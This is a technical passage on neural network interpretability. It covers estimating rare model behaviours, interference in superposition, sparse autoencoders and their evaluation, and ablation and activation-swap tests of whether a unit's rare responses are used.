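Wu and Hilton's alternative uses the model's final activations and doesn't need to find a triggering input. It splits each activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts vary independently. In their experiments, it beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

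In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ranked the methods differently from Wu and Hilton on the same models and types of text. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while recombining activations tended to overestimate. Different scoring may explain much of the disagreement. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, which removed the zeros but required knowing the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu left the estimates unadjusted and used a score that can handle zeros.

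They also introduced a method that approaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. At each stage, the program keeps the activation vectors closest to producing the event, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them get further from the event than that stage's cutoff. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered. It generally did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and worse when underestimates counted much more.

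These experiments concern output tokens, and the methods would be harder to apply to exceptions. An artificial activation vector has no corresponding window, so a program can't check whether the rule predicts that the unit stays silent. The program could instead estimate how often the unit fires in total and subtract the firings that the rule explains. But if the unit fires once in 1,000 windows and exceptions occur once in a million, an error of 0.1 percent in the total would be as large as the exception rate. Importance sampling keeps the window, but its estimate may be zero. With either method, the estimate applies only to the chosen input distribution, and both papers drew each input token independently of the others. Wu and Hilton suggest that a generative model could supply more realistic text.

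### Interference that adds up

A strong response to a constructed input may not come from a second feature at all. Suppose that a unit responds with strength 1 to its usual feature. Another 10,000 features overlap with it slightly, and each contributes 0.05 when fully present. An ordinary input contains only a few of them, so the interference is small. An optimised input might contain all 10,000 at a strength of 0.01, giving a total of

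10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

The unit responds to this input five times as strongly as to its usual feature, even though none of the 10,000 features alone could produce more than a twentieth of that usual response. The input's length (the square root of the sum of squares) is no greater than that of an input with a single feature at full strength. This input breaks the rule, but it doesn't show that the unit encodes any particular unrelated feature.

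Elhage and colleagues measured this effect in their toy models. They calculated the most damaging change to the input that was no longer than a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in real networks.

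Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had fewer dimensions than classes, so the class directions overlapped. Attacks found by following gradients closely matched the best attacks calculated from these overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

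That last result is less surprising given the task. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. When each class had its own dimension, any change large enough to alter the network's answer also made the new answer correct.

Attacks on image classifiers still succeeded after the bottleneck was removed, but they followed the overlaps less closely. In ten-class classifiers, the correlation between the overlaps and the attacks' effects on other classes fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary. A strong response to an optimised input may therefore come from a stored feature, from accumulated interference, or from some other weakness in the network.

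### Checking a constructed exception

Simplifying the input helps tell these cases apart. If thousands of small contributions produce the response, removing half of them should cut it by about half, from 5 to 2.5 in the example above. If a single stored feature produces it, some small part of the input should be enough to preserve most of the response.

A threshold can make accumulated interference look like a response to one specific pattern. If a unit has a bias of −4, small contributions totaling 5 give an activation of 1, and removing a fifth of that total silences the unit. Removing either word of "social security" can also silence a neuron that detects the phrase. Measuring the weighted sum before the bias and ReLU can distinguish the two cases. With accumulated interference, the sum falls gradually as parts of the input are removed, while a phrase detector's sum should drop sharply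 when either word is removed.

For text, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for the token at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, that exact token is important. A researcher could also separately test each trigger in a prompt such as "ie example, if". Since "example" activates the neuron on its own, the prompt combines several known triggers and is not evidence of a new feature.

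It also helps to check whether the simplified pattern occurs in natural data. Once the search produces a specific phrase, an ordinary text search can scan billions of tokens for it, and the network only has to run on the passages that contain it. If the unit fires on the phrase in many different passages, the response doesn't depend on the rest of the constructed input, but if it doesn't fire, something else in that input contributed to the response.

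Pythia's training text is public, so a researcher can also search it for the phrase. If the phrase never appears, the model can't have learned a feature specifically for it, but the model may still respond because the phrase resembles something in the training text.

A natural phrase that activates the unit by itself is good evidence of an unrelated response, but one large overlap can produce the same result even if training did not favour that response. In the earlier example with two units, feature B activates the first unit at 0.6 and would pass both checks whether or not later layers use that activation.

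## Dictionary learning: splitting one unit's activation into features

When a unit fires against its rule, dictionary learning can suggest which feature made it fire. The method fits a large set of directions to a layer's activations, so that the activations on each input are approximately a weighted sum of a few directions. Each unit's activation is then approximately a sum of terms, one from each of those directions, and a researcher can compare the terms that are large when the rule holds with those that are large when it fails.

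### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually fit the directions with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a longer, mostly zero list and then rebuilds them from it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the following version. The input a is the list of a layer's activations at one token. An encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

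f_i = ReLU(w_i · (a − b) + c_i)

The weights w_i and the bias c_i belong to that feature, while the list b is the same for all of them. A decoder then rebuilds the activations:

â = b + Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is a direction of length 1 with one entry for every unit, and the directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises the average over inputs of

|a − â|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. The penalty matters because a dictionary usually has more features than the layer has units, so many combinations of strengths would reproduce the same activations. Another common design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for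 each input.

Bricken and colleagues turned to dictionary learning after failing to train language models whose neurons each had one meaning. They explain the failure with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when A occurs and otherwise gives the other three tokens equal probability. The average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. An autoencoder minimises squared error, which may not create the same incentive.

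### One unit's activation as a sum

To split the activation of a single unit u, a researcher takes entry u of each list:

a_u = b_u + Σ f_i(x) d_(i,u) + e_u(x)

Here f_i(x) is the strength of feature i on input x, d_(i,u) is the weight of its direction on unit u, and their product is the feature's contribution. The residual e_u(x) is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. The equation holds for any dictionary, even a random one, because the residual makes up the difference. It is informative only when a few contributions account for most of the activation.

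The researcher first lists the dictionary features with a large weight on u and records how often each one is active in a large sample of text. The researcher then averages each feature's contribution separately over windows that satisfy the rule and over exceptions. The table shows an example with invented numbers for a unit whose rule is "fires on the second token of 'social security'".

| Term | How often active | Weight on unit | Rule window | Exception 1 | Exception 2 |
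|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias b_u | always | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Social security" | 1 in 1,000 | 0.60 | 10 × 0.60 = 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government prose | 1 in 50 | 0.05 | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess notation | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0 | 12 × 0.40 = 4.8 | 0 |
| Residual | – | – | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Activation a_u | – | – | 6.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

The phrase feature explains why the unit follows its rule, and the chess feature explains the first exception. No feature in the dictionary explains the second exception, so almost all of the unit's activation there is in the residual. Averaged over all windows, the phrase feature contributes 1,250 times as much as the chess feature, so ranking features by average contribution would put the chess feature far down the list.

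The comparison is more reliable with a third group of windows, which resemble the exceptions but don't activate the unit. If every exception comes from a chess forum, features for forum posts and short sentences will also be active on the exceptions. Comparing the exceptions with forum posts on which the unit is inactive removes these features. This requires more than one exception, because if 100 features are active on each input, one of them always has the largest contribution, whether or not it is meaningful.

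Weights alone can also be misleading, because most directions are spread over many units. In a replication published alongside Towards Monosemanticity, Neel Nanda found that 4 percent of the features were explained well by one neuron, another 4 percent by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92 percent were spread more widely. A feature with a modest weight on u can still contribute a lot to u's activation when its strength is high.

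The encoder may also attribute activation to the wrong feature. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could cause. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof has no direct connection with the sprinkler. The paper proves that when directions overlap, an encoder that computes each strength from one weighted sum cannot always give the correct probability that a feature is present. In the chess example, if the directions for chess and "social security" overlapped, the phrase feature might become active on chess notation, and the exception would then seem to come from the feature that explains the rule.

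### Features that no neuron showed

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, which they trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. They fitted autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features to 8 billion of its activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens are Arabic script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its activation is above 5. No single neuron clearly responds to Arabic script. The researchers checked the 20 strongest examples for each neuron and found Arabic script only once, for a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English. The neuron whose activations best match the feature responds to text in a mixture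 of non-English languages, little of it Arabic.

They found the same pattern for a feature that responds to DNA sequences written as long strings of A, C, G and T. DNA makes up a tiny share of the examples that activate the best-matching neuron, and none of the top examples for the neuron with the largest weight in the feature's direction. A rule for either neuron could leave out DNA and still pass an ordinary check. One of the larger dictionaries also has a feature for "prime factors", a phrase that neuron 70M.L1.N111, in a different model, responds to along with many others.

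To compare features and neurons more generally, one member of the team scored 412 ranges of activation, from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The score, out of 14, measured how clear an interpretation was and how well it fitted. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the annotator could not guess what the typical neuron represented. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in loss that the layer normally provides. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5 percent.

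These results are good evidence that a dictionary can separate responses that neurons mix, but they provide little evidence about very rare responses. Arabic script is about as common in the training text as "social security" is in the table, and more than a thousand times as common as the chess notation. The 4,096 features included 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million examples, and 168 that never fired in 100 million. The researchers excluded both groups. They could interpret almost none of the very rare features and believe that the autoencoder's training produced them. A real feature as rare as the chess notation would be hard to distinguish from these by frequency alone.

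### Splitting units in InceptionV1

Dictionaries can also split particular units in image models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on the model's first five layers, which earlier researchers had studied by hand. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as there were units in the activations used for training. Each training run used 5 billion lists of activations, sampled from ten positions in every ImageNet training image. Because many positions show plain backgrounds, Gorton sampled positions with larger activations more often.

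The clearest case is unit 359 in layer mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split its activation mainly into three features: a detector for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum strength fell, while that of each single-curve feature rose. This supports the suspicion. If the two curves usually appeared together, a stronger penalty should have favoured the combined feature, because one active feature is penalised less than two.

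Gorton's dictionary also divided unit 44 in layer conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not categorise, into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and certain fine textures. Unit 376 in mixed3b, which detects boundaries and prefers fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. These two features are related, so a broader rule might have been enough to describe the unit.

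The dictionary also contained curve detectors that had not been found in any single unit. Researchers had already examined the curve-detecting units at every level of activation, but none of those units preferred curves at certain orientations. Gorton tested the new features on drawn curves with many orientations and radii, and several of them preferred the missing orientations.

Gorton presents these as examples from an early study rather than a systematic test. The examples also involve curves, edges and textures, which are common in photographs. Choosing positions with large activations saves computation but doesn't help with a rare feature whose activations are weak.

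### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what is in a layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. Transcoders, which Shi and colleagues place in a separate family of methods, replace the computation. A transcoder takes a block of neurons' input and learns to predict the block's output through sparse features. Researchers can then use virtual weights to connect features in different layers.

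The transcoder replaces the whole block, so its directions describe the block's output and have no entry for neuron u. This is a drawback for studying a rule about one neuron, because the decomposition into contributions to a_u doesn't apply. A researcher could instead train a sparse network to predict the neurons' activations from the block's input. Its directions would have an entry for every neuron, and its encoder would use only information available before the neurons fired.

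### Why the rarest features are the hardest to learn

A short calculation shows how little a dictionary gains from a rare feature. Suppose that a feature is present in a share p of inputs with strength s, and that its direction is at right angles to the others. If the dictionary leaves it out, each occurrence adds s² to the loss. If the dictionary includes it, the autoencoder chooses the strength f that minimises

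(s − f)² + λf.

The minimum is at f = s − λ/2, so including the feature lowers the average loss by

p (s − λ/2)².

A feature weaker than λ/2 never becomes active. For a stronger feature, the average gain from adding it to the dictionary is proportional to how often it occurs. The dictionary has limited space, and using a direction to describe a common feature more finely can bring a larger gain than using it for a rare feature. If a feature occurs in one window in 100 and an additional direction reduces its error by 1 percent of s², the average gain is 0.0001 s². Adding a feature that occurs once in a million windows gains at most 0.000001 s². In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues counted over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

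Very large dictionaries can still include rarer features. If the nth most common feature occurs in one window in n, a dictionary that learned features strictly in order of frequency would need a million features to include one that occurs once in a million windows. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they enlarged their dictionaries, which suggests that even the largest was incomplete.

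Autoencoders also learn rare features slowly. Vafaii and colleagues show that the average training signal for a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. Under plain gradient descent, the direction of a feature that is active once in a million inputs takes at least 1,000 times as long to approach its final position as that of a feature active once in 1,000. Many autoencoders are trained with Adam, an optimiser that partly compensates for this. In a simplified analysis, it lowers the minimum ratio to the square root of 1,000, about 32. The amount of data limits learning too. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion tokens, but only 50 times in 50 million.

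Vafaii and colleagues devised BeFOND to counter the slow learning by rescaling each update to cancel the effect of frequency. The cancellation is exact only under idealised conditions. They tested BeFOND on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, using a dictionary of the same size. It detected the least frequent quarter of the features better than any of the autoencoders they compared it with. This is the most direct evidence that better training can recover rarer features, although the activations were synthetic and the dictionary had room for every feature.

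### Rare features in the residual or inside other features

A feature without its own direction can end up almost entirely in the residual. Suppose that a rare feature with direction r occurs only in German text, in a share q of it, and that the dictionary has a single feature for German, whose true direction is g. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the direction that minimises squared error is

g + q r.

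If q is one in 1,000, the German feature includes only a thousandth of the rare feature's effect on the unit. On an exception, the other 99.9 percent stays in the residual. The overall reconstruction can still be very accurate, because this error affects very few inputs.

Giving the rare feature its own direction doesn't always separate it from German. If g and r have length 1 and are at right angles, two separate features, each at strength 1, have a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activations at strength √2, so its penalty is smaller. The dictionary may therefore learn a feature for "German text with the rare property" and leave its general German feature inactive there. Researchers call this absorption. The unit's response to German then appears as part of its response to the rare feature, which makes the rare response look larger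 than it is.

Large dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the narrow features as together covering about the same inputs as the broad one, with little overlap between them. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three when they increased the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 features. One responds mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. A unit that follows one rule about base64 could therefore have large weights from several features, so researchers should group features that respond to similar inputs before concluding that a unit is polysemantic.

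With synthetic data, researchers can count the features an autoencoder misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. The features' frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 316,000. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

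The training method can evidently affect how many features are recovered as much as their frequency does. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another design, BatchTopK, found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a similar result for features that systematically occur together. None of 200 autoencoders recovered the full set of true features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. The median similarity between a learned direction and the nearest true one was 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. A small residual is therefore weak evidence that the contributions come from features the network represents.

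### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so researchers judge a dictionary by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how informative those scores are by restricting what an autoencoder could learn. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text. In one version, the decoder's feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third version fixed the encoder's weights instead.

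| Evaluation | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted scores in the table are close to the trained ones, but the restricted autoencoders could still have learned a good deal about the real features within the limit of 0.8. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can move until its cosine with that feature is 0.6 and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

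Completely fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did worse on some tests. They explained only 58 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained directions. But in one comparison, fixed and trained directions both detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders, and they did not test transcoders.

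*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found a similar effect of dictionary size in image models. Even an untrained autoencoder matched labelled concepts better as its dictionary grew, so the study subtracted the untrained score from the trained one. A similar comparison would help with a single unit. If a trained dictionary attributes the exceptions to one feature, that result means little when a random dictionary of the same size does so just as neatly.

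Another control replaces the model instead of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders produced similarly interpretable features for trained language models and for models with random weights. In an earlier test with shuffled weights, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues found many features for single tokens but could make little sense of the others. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement, since an automated test can easily give a high score to a feature that fires on one token. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited a standard set of tests for autoencoders, concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, and found the others noisier than expected.

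There is also evidence that dictionaries find something real. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and fitted a new dictionary to it. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites proofs that if features occur in rich enough combinations, only one dictionary of a given size can describe every input with a given small number of features. It predicts that features from small dictionaries should persist in larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different data should overlap. Rare features are the least likely to meet this condition in a finite sample, because they appear in few combinations. Plascencia's results also suggest that training may not find the best dictionary even when there is only one.

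### Using a dictionary to test a rule

A dictionary can suggest exceptions to a unit's rule before anyone observes them. The researcher lists every feature with a substantial weight on the unit, including rare ones, and collects inputs that activate each feature but don't satisfy the rule. The researcher then runs the original network on those inputs to see whether the unit fires. Until this test, a rare feature on the list is only a possible exception, since its direction may be wrong or its label misleading.

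Feature labels need particular care because they are local rules themselves. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this objection to the label of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, which Anthropic found in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet and named after its strongest examples. Most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability test has a similar weakness. It bases each description on at most 15 of a feature's strongest examples and checks it on 100 passages, so it could easily miss a rare second response.

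If the hypothesis is right, chess notation will activate the unit in the table even without "social security" nearby. The researcher could test this with games from several sources, along with seat numbers and postcodes that look like chess moves. If the unit fires on the games but not on the lookalikes, it responds to chess notation, even if the dictionary's direction is inaccurate. If it fires on all of them, the label was too narrow, and a feature for short codes may be responsible. If it doesn't fire on most of the games, the dictionary has probably attributed the activation to the wrong feature.

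The rule may have exceptions even when the list contains no unrelated feature, because the list can only include features that the dictionary has learned. The second exception in the table, for example, would never appear on it. To look for others like it, the researcher can scan new text as before but rank the remaining windows by the size of the residual instead of the activation. Similar windows near the top may share a feature that the dictionary lacks.

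## Interventions: does the network use the rare response?

A dictionary may show that a unit fires on chess notation, but later layers might not use that response. To test whether they do, researchers change the unit's activation while the network is running and measure the effect on the output.

### Three readings of an exception

The network may store the unrelated feature and use it through this unit. It may store the feature but use it only through other units, or not at all. Or the rare response may be noise, an accidental overlap that later layers filter out.

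The unit's activations can be identical in all three cases. In the earlier two-unit example, "social security" produces the activations (1, 0) and an unrelated feature produces (0.6, 0.8). A later unit can detect the phrase by computing

ReLU(a₁ − 0.75a₂).

If nothing else reads this layer, the first unit's response of 0.6 to the unrelated feature is noise, and the second unit's activation cancels it. But another later unit might detect the unrelated feature, and it could do so in either of two ways:

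ReLU(1.25a₂)

ReLU(1.5a₁ + 2a₂ − 1.5)

Both formulas give 1 for the unrelated feature and 0 for the phrase. Setting a₁ to zero on an input with the unrelated feature leaves the upper formula at 1 but reduces the lower one to 0.1, so only the lower formula depends on the first unit to respond to the feature.

| Reading | Silence this unit on exceptions | Remove the feature from the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
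| Used through this unit | Loss rises | Loss rises |
| Stored, but not used through this unit | No change | Loss rises if later layers read it from other units |
| Noise that later layers filter out | No change | No change |

If silencing the unit lowers the loss, the response was interference that later layers did not filter out. If no later layer uses a stored feature, the last two interpretations predict the same results, and the difference between them doesn't affect the network's behaviour. Removing a feature from the whole layer requires knowing its direction, so the right-hand column is only as reliable as the dictionary that supplied the direction.

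### Ablating the unit

The simplest test is to set the unit to zero and compare the increase in loss on windows that satisfy the rule with the increase on exceptions. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. The comparison should include the tokens after the window, since the unit may affect later predictions.

Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that appear to detect French. They fixed one neuron at zero for every token and measured how the loss changed on several kinds of text. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the loss on French sequences rose by an average of 8 percent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron raised it by only 0.2 percent. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed. The smaller model has about 12,000 neurons and the larger one about 524,000. The larger model can spread its handling of French over many more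 neurons, so the smaller effect of ablating one doesn't mean that the model uses French features less.

These figures concern the neuron's main response. The neuron also fires on French names in English text, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that response. Such names are rare, so even a large increase in loss on them would hardly change the average for English. A direct test would be to collect English sentences with French names and measure the loss from each name onward.

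Average accuracy can hide the damage caused by removing a unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from an image classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each category had the same number of test images, so a 23-point drop in one category lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

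For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Some of these drops are probably partly due to chance, since each is the largest of 365 and each category has 200 test images. The result for the bed unit is more convincing because the categories that lost the most accuracy are ones in which beds matter.

In text, the average can hide a rare feature even more completely. Suppose ablating a unit adds 0.1 to the loss on each occurrence of "social security" and 1 on each occurrence of chess notation. If the phrase occurs in one window in 1,000 and the notation in one in a million, the phrase adds 0.0001 to the average loss and the notation only 0.000001, even though the damage to each chess window is ten times as large.

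Small effects also take many exceptions to measure. If ablation adds an average of 0.005 to the loss on exceptions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average exceeds two standard errors only after about 1,600 exceptions. At one exception per million windows, a researcher would have to scan 1.6 billion windows, so collecting or writing texts that contain the feature is usually better.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Zero and the average are almost the same for a ReLU unit that seldom fires, but zero may be far outside the normal range of a unit that is usually active. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the average as different doses of the same intervention and notes that these doses can have different effects.

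Ablating a neuron may also damage everything the model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that masking as few as three carefully chosen neurons could make a model with billions of parameters collapse. In the 70-billion-parameter models it examined further, performance collapsed on all seven benchmarks. Ablating such neurons would raise the loss on chess notation, but only because it raises the loss everywhere. To count as evidence that the network uses the unrelated feature, the damage on exceptions must exceed the damage on similar text without that feature.

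### Replacing the activation with the rule's prediction

Ablation removes the unit's common response along with the rare one. To separate them, a researcher can replace the activation a(x) with the rule's prediction r(window) on every input. This changes nothing where the rule is accurate. Where the unit activates but the rule predicts no activation, the replacement removes only the activation that the rule doesn't explain.

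OpenAI's 2023 project used this idea to score explanations of neurons. The ablation score that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* is

score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average).

D(predicted) measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the neuron's activations are replaced with the predicted ones. D(average) measures the change when they are replaced with the neuron's average activation. A score of 1 means the predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the constant average. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes *Automated Interpretability* that this score takes a lot of compute, so the project mostly relied on correlation.

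The ablation score can still miss a rare feature because it averages over all the text. Suppose that fixing the unit at its average, which is close to zero, disturbs the output equally on each phrase and each exception. The rule predicts every phrase correctly and misses every exception. If the phrase is 1,000 times as common, the score is

1 − 1/1,001 ≈ 0.999.

The score would be about 1 on windows with the phrase and about 0 on exceptions, so researchers should report the two groups separately.

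There is some evidence that describing more of a unit's responses improves ablation scores. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) introduced a method for image models that can identify several roles for the same neuron. When its descriptions supplied the activations, the scores were more than three times as high as those of earlier descriptions. The method may also describe the main role better, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the additional roles.

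A related approach changes a neuron's activation only when it falls within a certain range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that a neuron's activations for different concepts tend to cluster around different strengths, with limited overlap. Masking only one concept's range disturbed other concepts less than masking the whole neuron did. Range-based masking would help if chess notation and "social security" activated a unit at clearly different strengths. It would help less with Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" neurons, because their activations for the phrase and for unrelated inputs overlap.

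Replacing many units at once is a much harsher test. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a transcoder with 32,768 units to replace a block of neurons in a small Pythia model. A language model then predicted each unit's activation from a one-sentence explanation and the text. Even after they adjusted the predictions to match how often each unit fires, the Pythia model's loss was about as high as when they set the transcoder's output to zero.

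Before this adjustment, the main problem was that explanations predicted firing when units were silent. Only 32 units are active on each token, so if every explanation made this error on just 1 percent of tokens, more than 300 units would wrongly appear active. The actual error rate was about 20 percent. The adjustment removed many of these errors but also some correct predictions. An unrelated feature causes the opposite error: the unit fires when the rule predicts it won't. To measure the feature's effect, a researcher should replace one unit at a time and look at the exceptions to the rule.

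### Swapping activations between inputs

In a swap, researchers run the network on one input, record an activation, and insert it while the network processes another input. If the activation carries a concept, the output should reflect that concept as it appeared in the first input. For example, suppose researchers record an activation on "The year after 2000 is" and insert it while the network processes "The year after 2023 is". If that activation carries the year, the network should answer 2001.

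Huang and colleagues' audit had found even OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations unreliable. They used swaps to test whether the explained neurons control GPT-2 XL's behaviour. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and wrote two tasks for each. In one task, the model had to convert miles to kilometres, and in another it had to name a country's capital. For each task, they collected at least 30 words or phrases that the model handled correctly and randomly paired the resulting prompts to make 256 test pairs. A swap succeeded if the model gave the other prompt's answer.

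The researchers ranked neurons by how well OpenAI's explanations linked them to the concept, by how closely their activations followed it, and at random. They then swapped between 1 and 100 percent of the neurons in each ranking. Neurons chosen by explanation did better than random ones only when the explanations were about numbers, and even then they fell far short of the neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons ranked by activation produced about 80 percent of the full effect. In the middle and later layers, the effect appeared only when the researchers swapped neurons in several consecutive layers. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

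This is good evidence that the explanations are poor guides to editing the model. It is weaker evidence that single neurons don't matter, because a swap had to produce the complete expected answer to count. The two-unit example shows why this requirement may be too strict. Suppose later layers compute ReLU(1.5a₁ + 2a₂ − 1.5). Copying the first unit's activation of 0.6 into an input where both units are silent gives ReLU(0.9 − 1.5) = 0, so the swap seems to do nothing. But copying a zero into the first unit on an input that contains the unrelated feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.1. The first unit is therefore necessary for detecting the feature, but not sufficient.

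A researcher testing a unit that responds to chess notation should therefore swap the unit's activations in both directions between chess texts and similar texts without chess. Recording how much the probability of the expected continuation changes is also better than recording only whether the answer flips.

Researchers can also test whether a network uses the rare response without altering its activations, by choosing inputs that should mislead it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced how each neuron in CLIP affects the output through later attention layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images, and its effect often corresponded to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They used these pairings to generate images that made CLIP choose the wrong class, so later layers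 evidently don't filter out all the unrelated responses. The responses caused errors on these images, so the experiment doesn't establish that CLIP benefits from them elsewhere.

### Reading a unit with its neighbours

Gurnee and colleagues' three "social security" neurons show that a group of neurons can carry information that no single member carries reliably. Some unrelated inputs activate these neurons more strongly than the phrase does, so no threshold on one neuron can isolate the phrase. But the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from all other combinations the researchers observed.

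Summing the three neurons' activations distinguishes the phrase because their unrelated responses seldom coincide. Suppose the phrase activates each neuron at 1, while other inputs activate only one of the three, at up to 2. The sum is then 3 for the phrase and at most 2 for anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. An input that activated two of the neurons at 1.5 would also sum to 3 and be mistaken for the phrase. The researchers could check only combinations that occurred in their text, so a rare phrase might still cause this error.

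With this readout, the threshold removes each neuron's unrelated responses as noise, but those responses may be useful to a different later unit. For example, one of the three neurons might fire on "International Coven" together with two different neurons, and another unit could add their activations to detect that phrase. Silencing a neuron on an exception measures the combined effect on all the later units that receive its output, while ablating single connections can show which of those units depend on it.

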